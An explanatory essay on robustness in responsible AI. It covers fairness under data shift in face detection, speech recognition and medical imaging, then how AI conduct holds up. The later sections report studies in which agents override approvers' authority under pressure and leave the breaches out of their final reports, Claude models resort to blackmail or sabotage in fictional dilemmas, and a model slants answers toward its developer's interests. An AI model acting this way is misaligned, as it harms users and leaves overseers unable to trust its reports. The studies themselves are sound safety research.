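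| share of P farther than τ from the boundary − share of everyone else farther than τ from the boundary |

counting only inputs that the model classifies correctly. In their illustration, a classifier is 100% accurate for two subgroups, but a disturbance of a given size can change the answer for 70% of one and only 30% of the other, so the bias is 40 points. A different boundary, also 100% accurate, exposes 30% of each, and its bias is zero.

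Nobody can calculate these distances exactly for a large neural network, so Nanda and colleagues used attacks to estimate upper bounds and randomised smoothing to estimate lower bounds. To check the estimates, they used a simple model whose distances they could calculate, and tested whether each method correctly classified 151 groups of images as more or less robust than the rest. The classification was correct for 83% of the groups with attacks but only 67% with randomised smoothing, where guessing would give about 50%. Of the 151 groups, 130 were picture categories from the CIFAR collections, so the check mostly concerned animals and objects such as cats and trucks.

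In tests on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, models that guessed a person's age bracket were less robust for faces labelled Black than for the others, and more robust for faces labelled Asian. This held for every network in the comparison, which suggests that the data is part of the cause. For some other groups, robustness varied from one network to another. Nanda and colleagues consider guessing age from faces a flawed task and use it only to show that the bias exists.

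### Faces in poor images

Ordinary disturbances also affect groups unequally. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, tested six systems that find faces in photographs, three sold by Amazon, Microsoft and Google and three from academic research. They applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, at all five severities, to 66,662 photographs, producing about five million corrupted images.

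Damage to images always had more effect for the oldest people than for middle-aged people. In the one dataset with information on skin type, damage affected every system more when the images showed people with darker skin. In 19 of 24 combinations of system and dataset, damage had more effect on images of people who looked masculine. This surprised the researchers because earlier studies of face recognition had found more errors for women. They suggest that hair may make women's heads look larger in the image but had no data to test this. The commercial systems were no fairer than the academic ones.

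Dooley and colleagues had no correct answers for these photographs, so they compared each system's output on a damaged image with its output on the original. A face that a system misses in both versions therefore counts as stable. The comparison shows for whom the output changes most, but not whose faces the systems miss most often overall.

Compression is a less obvious disturbance. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) examined face recognition on portraits compressed to about a thousand bytes. Error rates stayed low and the ranking of the groups hardly changed, but the gaps between groups grew, sharply with the JPEG 2000 format. Software had estimated the skin tones and ages in one of the two datasets, so some people may be in the wrong group.

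Testers have to examine groups and conditions together to find out whether poor conditions reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. *CIFA* (2026) found that poor image quality and strong lighting caused the largest drops in accuracy on two face datasets. As it notes, those results alone cannot show whether the drops are larger for some groups, nor can each group's overall accuracy show how bad light affects that group.

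### Accents in noise

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some accents than with others, even in a quiet room. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found 1.5 to 2 times as many word errors for people who speak English as a second language as for native speakers. It also found that a system's error rate on clean recordings doesn't reliably predict its error rate for non-native accents or noisy audio.

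In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) studied accent and noise together. They tested nine speech recognisers on about 43,000 recordings, first clean and then with noise, echo, inserted silence or missing fragments, each at three levels. Their main measure divides the highest group error rate by the lowest, so a value of 1 means that all groups have the same error rate.

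Qwen3-1.7B was the fairest model across accents on clean audio, with a ratio of 1.82. Moderate background noise raised its ratio to 2.96, the largest relative increase of any model. Its error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian accents. Noise is unlikely to have helped with Canadian accents, so that small improvement is probably due to chance, and it makes the ratio look somewhat worse than it should. Still, a buyer who chose this model for its fairness on clean audio would not have known how fair it is in noisy conditions.

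When the researchers inserted a silence a quarter as long as the recording, the ratio for Whisper-small, an older model, rose from 3.23 to 15.0. Errors for African accents more than quadrupled, while those for Canadian accents barely changed. The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency to invent words, which the silence triggered for some accents but not others. The effect did not increase steadily with longer silences.

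Someone could also exploit such differences. In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) made inaudible changes to recordings in seven accents. By aiming these changes at the internal features that one speech recogniser used to tell accents apart, Parekh widened the gap in error rates between accents from 21.3 to 31.8 points. Changes in random directions had less effect.

### Fairness at a new hospital

A developer who finds a performance gap between groups can often close it, but the correction may not last when the system is used in a new setting. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 12,024 cases from the United States to recognise skin conditions. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 points on other American cases, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases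 from Colombia.

To find out what had changed, the researchers drew a diagram showing that age and sex affect which conditions people get, and that all of these affect the photographs. They then compared the two countries one step at a time, for example by comparing how common each condition was after weighting the patients so that age and sex matched. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions differed in frequency between the countries even among comparable patients, and the photographs differed. Most methods for carrying fairness over to a new site assume that only one of these changes.

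Their second study shows that correcting a model's unfairness in one setting can worsen it in another. The model predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. Its accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups, both in the general units where it was trained and in specialised heart units. The researchers adjusted its predictions to equalise error rates across ages in the general units, which reduced the gap there to 0.8 points but widened it to 11.4 in the heart units.

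A likely reason is that the two kinds of unit had different patterns of unfairness. Before the correction, patients aged 45 to 64 did worse than others in the general units but better in the heart units. An adjustment that helped them in the general units would have increased their advantage in the heart units.

For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from five other collections. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a much less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. The study covered 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a way of grouping patients. In five of them, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relation was positive but weak. For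 fairness across ages in detecting fluid around the lungs, however, the correlation between Boston and elsewhere was 0.98.

Another of their models was trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays. At Stanford, it wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, which left a gap of 3.2 points. As in the example of groups A and B, the model did worse for both groups, and the gap opened because its performance fell by different amounts.

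### Which kinds of fairness survive?

Whether a model stays fair when it is used in a new setting can depend on how fairness is defined. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines a label shift in which a disease becomes more or less common in one group than in another but still looks the same in each. Suppose a model flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups, and the disease then becomes rarer in group B.

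| | Group A | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Ill patients whom the model flags | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Healthy patients whom the model flags | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All patients whom the model flags | 26% | 26% | 14% |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 69% | 69% | 32% |

The second and third rows stay equal across the groups, so the model still satisfies equalised odds, which requires every group to have the same error rate among ill patients and the same error rate among healthy patients. The fourth row breaks demographic parity, but this is hardly a problem because a healthier group should get fewer flags. The last row is more troubling because a flag is now much weaker evidence of illness for a patient in group B, and a doctor who doesn't know this may order too many invasive tests.

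So a hospital that asks whether a model "remains fair" has to say which of these numbers must stay equal. The result for equalised odds holds only if the disease looks the same as before, and Schrouff and colleagues found that it did not in Colombia.

### Gaps that close for the wrong reason

A disturbance can also shrink the gap between groups. In Dooley and colleagues' tests, the difference in results between people with darker and lighter skin disappeared in dim light. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of each recording, the ratio of error rates between ethnic groups fell for all nine recognisers. It fell because every group now had a very high error rate, so the lower ratio was not an improvement in fairness.

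A model with a smaller gap between groups can still serve the worse-off group less well. On clean recordings, the oldest model that Ginjala and colleagues tested, Wav2Vec2-large, had the smallest ratio of error rates between ethnic groups, 1.58, but got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong. Qwen3-1.7B had a ratio of 3.03, but its error rate for Black speakers was only 8.5%, the lowest of all nine models. The second model plainly serves Black speakers better, though they could still fairly object that its error rate for white speakers is 2.8%. Similarly, *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports that several models that write about chest X-rays had small gaps between groups mainly because they did poorly for everyone.

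Developers can produce this result by accident. In the disturbed conditions of the two-group example, the easiest way to close the 18-point gap is to reduce group A's accuracy to 72%. Group B gains nothing, and the average falls from 81% to 72%. Yang and colleagues warn that enforcing equal error rates often has this "leveling down" effect. Training for the worst-off group avoids the incentive to make group A worse, since only an improvement for group B would count. Whatever the method, readers need each group's error rate, not only the difference or ratio between them.

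### When training for robustness increases unfairness

In adversarial training, a model learns from inputs that have been altered, within a set limit, to cause the largest error. Xu and colleagues reported in 2021 that this can widen the differences in accuracy between classes.

Training a model to withstand disturbances can protect some classes but not others, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model tells three equally common skin conditions apart by a single measurement, which is always 0 for eczema, 1 for psoriasis and 10 for warts. Ordinary training can easily separate all three. Now suppose the model must withstand disturbances of up to 0.6. A case of eczema can then measure as much as 0.6 and a case of psoriasis as little as 0.4, so no boundary protects both. At best, training can protect warts and either eczema or psoriasis, leaving the other unprotected.

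If the model can't classify psoriasis correctly under the worst perturbations, it may also get undisturbed cases wrong. The worst-case loss for psoriasis is already 1 with the boundary at 0.7, and it stays at 1 if the boundary moves to 1.2, although the model then gets every ordinary case of psoriasis wrong. Training on the worst case alone therefore doesn't favor the first boundary over the second.

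A difference in accuracy between classes of images isn't always unfair, because a class of images is not a group of people. It becomes unfair when the class with lower accuracy matters more to some people, for instance if the model is less accurate on a condition that is more common among older patients. A developer who uses adversarial training should therefore check accuracy for each class and each group, on both clean and perturbed inputs.

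Equal error rates can conflict with other goals too. Yang and colleagues found that the models with the most equal error rates across ages tended to have the least equal calibration. A predicted risk of 30%, for example, might be about right for one age group but less accurate for another. Mathematicians have proved that a model generally can't have both equal error rates and equal calibration across groups.

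### Thresholds before retraining

The easiest remedy is to check the decision threshold, the score above which a model reports a disease. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. Within each hospital, it found no significant difference between race groups in how well any model ranked ill patients above healthy ones. But the models used one threshold for everyone, and at that threshold false alarm rates differed between the groups. The difference was significant for 107 models at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays, and for 54 models at the other, with a median of 6.

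A model can produce more false alarms in one group, and miss fewer of its ill patients, because it gives that group higher scores overall. This happens with a shared threshold of 0.5 if every score in group B is 0.1 higher than it would be in group A. Retraining on more balanced data may not help. Lotfinia and colleagues built further models on networks that had learned from race-balanced data, and the differences between groups remained. They recommend that hospitals check the thresholds for each group before paying for a new model, although they did not test a correction.

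A drawback of separate thresholds is that two patients with identical scores could get different answers because of their recorded race. Someone who judges similarity by the score will call that unfair. A defender can reply that the same score means different things in the two groups, so the patients are not similar. Separate thresholds can't resolve the old difficulty of deciding who counts as similar.

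When a disease becomes more or less common, thresholds also need updating. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proposes a method that estimates the disease's new frequency in each group from patients whose diagnoses are unknown, and adjusts the thresholds to match. This reduced fairness violations in the paper's experiments, but the method depends on the disease presenting the same way as before.

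### Training for fairness in new places

Developers can also change how they train a model. Nanda and colleagues reduced robustness bias by adding a penalty for differences between groups in the share of inputs that lie a safe distance from the decision boundary. Taturyan and colleagues combined several classifiers, each trained with different weights on the groups, to get a guarantee that holds for any mix of groups, so the mix doesn't have to be known in advance.

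Yang and colleagues compared several methods on X-rays. In ordinary models that looked for an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest adults and the oldest patients. Two methods, GroupDRO and DANN, closed that gap in Boston with little loss in overall performance. GroupDRO trains the model to improve its results for the worst-off group. DANN trains a second network to predict a patient's group from the model's internal numbers, and adjusts the model until those predictions fail.

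On data from other places, DANN left the smallest gaps between patient groups on average. The researchers also found that developers who want a model to be fair at other sites should choose the one whose internal numbers contain the least information about patients' groups, rather than the one with the smallest gap on the original data. They attribute this to models using age, sex or race as a shortcut to the diagnosis, which stops working in a new hospital.

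However, removing information about groups doesn't always help. When Parekh partly removed the features that a speech recogniser used to tell accents apart, its error rate rose and the gap between accents widened, because the recogniser also relied on those features to recognise words. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where sex can be a real cause of a disease, as in breast cancer. Developers therefore have to determine for each task whether a group attribute is a shortcut or a cause.

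In their survey, Barrainkua and colleagues note that methods for fairness and for distribution shift often resemble each other, since both try to make a model's internal numbers independent of a variable, which is the group for fairness and the site for distribution shift. Developers can apply one method after the other, but the survey cites work suggesting this can give poorer results than handling both problems at once.

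### Data from the places of use

Since no training method guarantees fairness after every kind of shift, Schrouff and colleagues also recommend changes before and after training. Developers can collect data early from the places where people will use the system, to test what differs there. They can choose a less risky task, such as outlining the affected area in an image for a doctor instead of naming the disease. After release, a hospital can first run the system alongside its usual procedures without acting on the results, then keep monitoring the system's fairness.

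Checking fairness across groups requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Yang and colleagues could check racial fairness in only two of the six X-ray collections they used, because the other four did not record race.

It also takes longer to gather enough monitoring data on small groups. If a tenth of a hospital's patients belong to group B, only about 20 of every 200 AI answers the hospital checks will concern them, so it should check extra cases from that group.

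## Does responsible behaviour survive a change of surroundings?

Besides being fair, a responsible system may have to follow rules, tell the truth, stay within its authority and refuse harmful requests, and any of these can fail in a new setting. Its conduct is robust if it still does these things after the change. Success at its task does not establish this.

Suppose an agent completes 800 of 1,000 customer requests whether or not its tools are faulty. It breaks a company rule in 10 requests without faults and in 50 with them. The agent is perfectly robust in task completion, but its violation rate rises from 1% to 5%, so it is robust on that measure only if the tolerance is at least 4 percentage points.

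The violations may be why completion held steady. Perhaps the identity check kept timing out, and in 40 cases the agent skipped it and made the requested change anyway. An agent that stopped in those cases would complete only 760 requests. Its ratio of disturbed to normal accuracy would be 0.95, compared with 1.0 for the agent that skipped the check, so a buyer who looked only at task robustness would wrongly prefer the agent that broke the rule.

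As with accuracy, a ratio can hide a change in conduct. If violations rise fivefold, from 1% of requests to 5%, the share of requests without a violation falls only from 99% to 95%, a ratio of 0.96. Rare violations also take many runs to measure, because the difference between one violation in 100 runs and five in another 100 could easily be due to chance.

### Skill without the intended goal

An agent can keep its skills in new surroundings but use them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate this experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One of their tests used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the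 researchers moved it to random places, the agent still skilfully reached the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin.

In training, the agent earned exactly the same reward for getting the coin as for going right, so it could not learn from the reward which goal its designers meant. The COVID-19 detectors that relied on the sharpness of an X-ray had a similar problem. Unlike the detectors, an agent acts, and one that competently pursues the wrong goal may do more damage than one that gets stuck at the first obstacle.

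To tell these two failures apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a run τ, the sequence of situations and actions:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

One test for whether an agent has misgeneralised its goal compares two probabilities for its run in new surroundings. The first is the probability of the run if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The second is the probability of the run if the agent is following a rule for choosing actions that serves no goal, averaged over many such rules. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new surroundings and the first probability is larger on average. Researchers have calculated both probabilities for a small grid world.

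Sometimes the training leaves open which goal is right. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake if the designers wanted it to seek lines but correct if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and nothing in the training distinguished the two goals.

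More varied training made agents in CoinRun pursue the coin far more reliably, even when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), kept the original training levels but let the agent keep learning in the new ones without any reward, and this agent also learned to go for the coin. This method requires a chance to practise in the new surroundings first, which a sudden change does not allow.

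The difficulty seen with coins also arises when language models learn values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about the values they were meant to have, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents, because the examples fitted more than one set of values.

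### Reworded dilemmas

A simple way to test a language model's moral judgement is to describe the same situation differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, all from 2025 or earlier, had to say whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that they needed more information. A fifth model rewrote the conflicts in 11 ways without changing what they were about. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all preserved the original conflict.

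Small edits to a dilemma, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of the models' verdicts. The models also contradicted themselves in 4% to 13% of cases when they judged the same text again, so the 7.5% is little evidence of fragility. Retelling the story from another point of view, for example in the third person, altered 24.3% of verdicts. In over a third of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same through the small edits but changed in a retelling, so a test that used only small edits would have missed these changes.

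The format of the question mattered even more. When prompts differed in where they put the instructions, or in whether they asked for the explanation before the verdict, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. For this part of the study, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose equal numbers of cases for four kinds of verdict, including "no one at fault", the least stable kind, so agreement may be higher for a typical mixture of cases. Even so, a company that tests a model in one format and sells it in another should not assume that the verdicts will stay the same.

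Other results are more reassuring. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 questions about which of two things to deal with first, and found no statistically reliable change in the choices of four models. The paraphrases were rewrites of a template, so they were probably closer to small edits than to retellings. In one question, steady rain is falling on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy dog in its waterproof coat. Only the painting is in danger, so a model that always chose the dog would be stable but, on most views, wrong.

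### Other languages and other users

The language of a conversation can also affect a model's judgements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey paper, describes attempts to repeat the Moral Machine experiment with language models as participants. The original experiment was a large study of how people think driverless cars should act in dilemmas. In work from 2025 that the survey cites, the models' judgements matched people's well in some languages and poorly in others.

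Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, looked at ordinary use instead. The company, which develops the Claude models, sampled 309,815 conversations in 20 languages and had Claude mark which of 339 values each reply expressed. It then placed the replies on four scales, including one from warmth to rigour, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. In Anthropic's example, someone who asks about a business plan in Hindi may come away with a better impression of it than someone who asks in Russian.

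The adjustments make this a fairer comparison, but the conversations still came from different people with different requests. If Claude recognises warmth more readily in Hindi than in Russian, that would also look like a difference in its values. A more direct test of the risk Anthropic describes would be to translate the same business plan into each language and count how many of its flaws the model points out.

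Facts about the user can also change a model's answers. In a 2026 interview with the researcher Owain Evans, Qureshi describes an experiment in which Claude estimated the probability that the AI investment bubble would burst. Its estimates were lower if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. One person's plans don't affect that probability, so this is a failure of truthfulness. The user could not notice it, because each user sees only one answer.

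### Rules, tools and long tasks

An agent has more ways to misbehave than a model that only gives opinions. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) tested agents on longer tasks and with less reliable tools, without anyone trying to mislead them. Both changes made the agents less likely to follow their constraints. Compliance fell more for users' explicit requirements than for common-sense ones, so a travel plan could look sensible and still break the traveller's stated conditions. But keeping to a traveller's budget is part of planning the trip, so some of this decline reflects reduced competence rather than worse conduct.

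*The Missing Boundary* (2026) put five models under strong pressure to finish tasks in ten areas of work, and each task offered an unsafe way to do so. When the researchers degraded the statement of the agents' limits, the agents overstepped those limits in 62% of runs. When the researchers restored the original statement and changed nothing else, the figure fell to zero and every run ended safely. Neither task difficulty nor the presence of a dangerous tool can therefore explain the violations.

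*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) shows that stating the rules clearly is not always enough to make agents follow them. It gave 12 open models office tasks that they could not finish without overriding someone else's authority, for example by going ahead without an approver's sign-off or a customer's consent. The user handed over the task and left, and a program told the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. This pressure to finish led to more violations. Almost all of the violations came after the agent had retrieved the rule, and in most of the runs examined for this, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agent's final report often left the violation out.

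Whether an agent follows a rule may depend partly on who states it. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents broke the same rules more often when they found them in the company's documents than when the user stated them. Perhaps training has taught models to treat a user's words as instructions and a document's words as information. If so, a company could reduce violations by repeating its most important rules in the instructions. But it can't repeat all of them, and an agent that works alone for days will come across many rules that nobody thought to mention.

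Access to tools alone can also change how a model behaves. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), two small models given tools for a harmless task broke constraints without being encouraged to. Llama 3.1 often broke them even in the simplest scenarios, while Mistral 7B broke them only when the scenarios became ambiguous or complex. A test that measured only the change between scenarios could therefore favour Llama 3.1.

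These are all experiments, but such behaviour also occurs in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases on real websites, where the effects were minimal.

### Which alignment training carries over?

Developers use alignment training to make a model behave as they intend. They can't train it on every situation it will meet, so the value of the training depends on how well it carries over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after an earlier generation of Claude models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In each dilemma, the model worked as an agent with a strong goal, which it could protect by doing something plainly unethical, such as blackmail or sabotage.

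The researchers concluded that the main cause was training that had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. The good behaviour it produced did not fully extend to a model acting through tools. An unfamiliar role made things worse, since Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

They then gave that model several kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved in three of the dilemmas. The amounts are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

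| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well and discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

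The last row is surprising. In those chats the user had the dilemma, and the AI used no tools and took no action, yet training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The team had Claude rewrite each reply to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate was 19%.

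Training on the advice also did better on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas had lowered the misbehaviour score on the test without improving the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it removes a warning sign while most of the problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from those it was trained on.

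Two other methods also worked. The first was training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The second method was to list tools in the chats used to train a model to handle harmful requests. The model improved faster on the dilemmas when the chats included these lists, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

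Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was much less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. *Teaching Claude Why* includes a clear case of poor generalisation, from training on similar dilemmas, and "often" allows for methods that do better. The accounts also differ in scope. The 1% rate covers only three dilemmas, a very small domain, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test. Lindsey is speaking of Claude's character in general, after Claude and other systems had been involved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on real people's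 systems.

The 1% is also likely to be somewhat too favourable, because the researchers tried many versions of their training data and used scores on the dilemmas to help choose among them. None of the successful advice chats resembled the dilemmas, but this selection meant that the dilemmas were no longer a fresh test. The audit is better evidence because nobody reports having used it to choose the data.

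Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide further support in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers already knew how to measure these failures. Lindsey's concern extends to behaviour that nobody has thought to test. Such behaviour is getting harder to spot because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

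For a developer, the practical lesson is that at least some of the tests should look nothing like the training data.

### Should conduct be stable at all?

Responsible conduct has to respond to some changes in circumstances, although most of these experiments treat a changed answer as a fault. A program that helps a landlord write a stern letter about late rent should give different advice once it learns that the tenant is in hospital, because repeating the same advice would be a kind of negligence. Anthropic likewise says it wants "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) found roughly that pattern in real conversations, where Claude expressed some values, such as transparency, in many kinds of context and others only in some.

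The case for stability is strongest when a change is irrelevant to the decision. As Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out, if verdicts depend on how someone tells a story, people who write well get better treatment than people who don't. Predictability matters too, because a bank can't give an agent access to its customers' accounts if the agent asks for consent only when the software is working properly.

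Whether a changed judgement counts as a failure depends on whether the correct answer has changed, and in ethics people often disagree about that. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call correctness undefined for such judgements. In one of their alterations, the narrator added "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", and the models tended to blame the narrator more. The study classes that sentence as a persuasion cue, but a sensible friend would treat it as evidence. When the narrator instead denied having done anything wrong, which adds no new fact, the denial often backfired.

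The models' sensitivity to point of view is partly defensible. A first-person account gives one side of a quarrel, so a careful reader discounts it a little, while a third-person account sounds like a neutral report. This could justify some of the 24.3%, but not the effect of the question's format, because asking for the explanation first gives no information about who was at fault.

Changes of verdict deserve more tolerance in close cases. The verdicts in the Reddit study were least stable where the dilemma was ambiguous, and anyone who gives yes-or-no judgements has to switch from one to the other somewhere. In such cases it would be better to say that both verdicts are defensible. A model that always gave the same firm answer would do well on a stability test by overstating its certainty. The survey of agentic models reports a similar tendency in the Moral Machine dilemmas, where larger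 models express nearly absolute preferences and people's are more graded.

A fair test needs two sets of paired cases. In the first set, the cases in each pair differ only in an irrelevant detail, so the model's answers should match. In the second, they differ in a small detail that matters morally, so the answers should differ. A model that refuses every request scores 100% on the first set and 0% on the second. People will disagree about which set some pairs belong in, so the testers should publish the pairs and leave the most disputed ones out of the test.

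Evaluators can treat languages in much the same way. Anthropic says it isn't sure how much of the variation between languages is desirable, since politeness conventions vary by place. But evaluators can test tone and substance separately. A warm reply in Hindi and a blunt one in Russian are both fine if they list the same flaws in a user's business plan.

Tolerance for breaking a few commitments, such as not acting without a customer's consent, should be close to zero in all circumstances. Any rule will sometimes be wrong, and an agent that can't depart from it will then do harm. But an agent can usually follow the rule and report the problem. In *Unfinished-Bench*, the agent could have left the task undone and reported which approval was missing.

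## Why is robustness counted as part of responsible AI?

Most lists of principles for responsible AI include robustness, because people need a system to work well for them in actual use, where conditions may differ from those in its tests. The European Union has also made robustness a legal requirement for some systems, though it has postponed the deadline for developers to comply.

### Robustness in statements of principle

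In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines that require trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. The group's more detailed requirements include "technical robustness and safety" and, separately, fairness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, regard these guidelines as the conceptual basis of the EU's later AI law. They quote the group's explanation that technically robust systems "reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm".

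The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles in the same year. One of them is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe, so that they work properly in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. Fairness comes under a different principle. NIST's voluntary 2023 framework also treats fairness separately, but it puts robustness under "valid and reliable", next to accuracy. The EU group and the OECD present robustness mainly as protection against harm, while NIST presents it mainly as part of good performance.

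Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, counted how many of 18 frameworks include each of six principles.

| Principle | Academic papers (4) | Governments and political bodies (8) | Companies (6) | Total (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 4 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Privacy | 4 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Transparency | 4 | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| Accountability | 4 | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| Safety | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
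| Robustness | 2 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Robustness has the lowest total, at 14 of the 18 frameworks, and only nine, half of the 18, name robustness itself. The other five, those of Australia, China, India, the United Kingdom and Microsoft, name reliability instead. Baker and Xiang include them because they consider the two ideas strongly related. This is generous, because a system can be reliable in the everyday sense if it gives consistent results under familiar conditions, whether or not it does so under new ones.

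Among the companies, Google and Samsung are not counted as including robustness. Google did have a principle against unintended results that create risks of harm, which partly overlaps with robustness.

The count shows that robustness is widely accepted as part of responsible AI, but it is weak evidence that organisations are right to include it, because they borrow from one another's lists. There are three arguments for including it.

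### The duty to prepare for foreseeable conditions

One argument starts from the risk that AI systems pose to other people:

1. Anyone who exposes others to a risk must take reasonable care to protect them in the conditions that can be foreseen.
2. People who develop or run an AI system expose others to the risk of its errors.
3. They can foresee that some conditions in use will differ from those of the tests.
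4. Unless they prepare for those conditions, the system may make harmful errors.

They must therefore prepare. The first premise is familiar from everyday life. A landlord has to keep a staircase safe at night as well as in daylight, because tenants will obviously use it in the dark.

A company can sometimes prepare for a perturbation without making the model itself robust. A taxi company that expects fog, for example, could keep its cars off the road. The argument supports either remedy as long as it protects people well enough.

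The word "foreseen" is a weak point because a developer who never looks for problems will foresee few of them, so the duty has to include a reasonable search. In hindsight, though, almost any failure looks foreseeable. People can disagree, for instance, about whether Waymo should have foreseen that hundreds of its cars would need help at once during San Francisco's power cut. Even so, developers can meet a duty limited to foreseeable conditions, unlike one based on the ISO/IEC 22989 wording "under any circumstances".

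Developers already want their products to work, so imposing this duty may also seem unnecessary. Nolte and colleagues report that the European Commission considered this point when it proposed the AI law. The Commission expected most businesses to make sure their products worked, but wanted a legal requirement to make "substandard operators" improve.

Robustness is also counted as part of responsible AI because the person who buys a system is often not the person at risk. An employer who buys software to sort job applications may never learn that it rejects good candidates whose CVs have an unusual layout. The candidates bear the loss, but they are not the developer's customers and can't switch to another product.

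### Qualities that last beyond the test

Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Robustness*, describe robustness as an enabler of other goals, including fairness, safety and accountability. Their reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. Fairness, safety and accountability matter because of what happens to people when a system is in use.
2. Before release, developers can demonstrate these qualities only under the conditions they test.
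3. Conditions in use will differ.
4. If a quality is not robust to the differences, the test gives little reason to expect it in use.

Anyone who demands that an AI system be fair, safe and accountable has the same reason to demand that it stay so when conditions change. Fairness, for example, can weaken when a system is used in a new place. Chest X-ray models that were fair in Boston were often less fair elsewhere.

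Accountability can fail in a similar way. Suppose a bank records the reasons for each loan decision on a remote server so that applicants can appeal. If the server fails and the system keeps making decisions without it, those decisions may be as accurate as before, but nobody will be able to explain them to the applicants who were refused.

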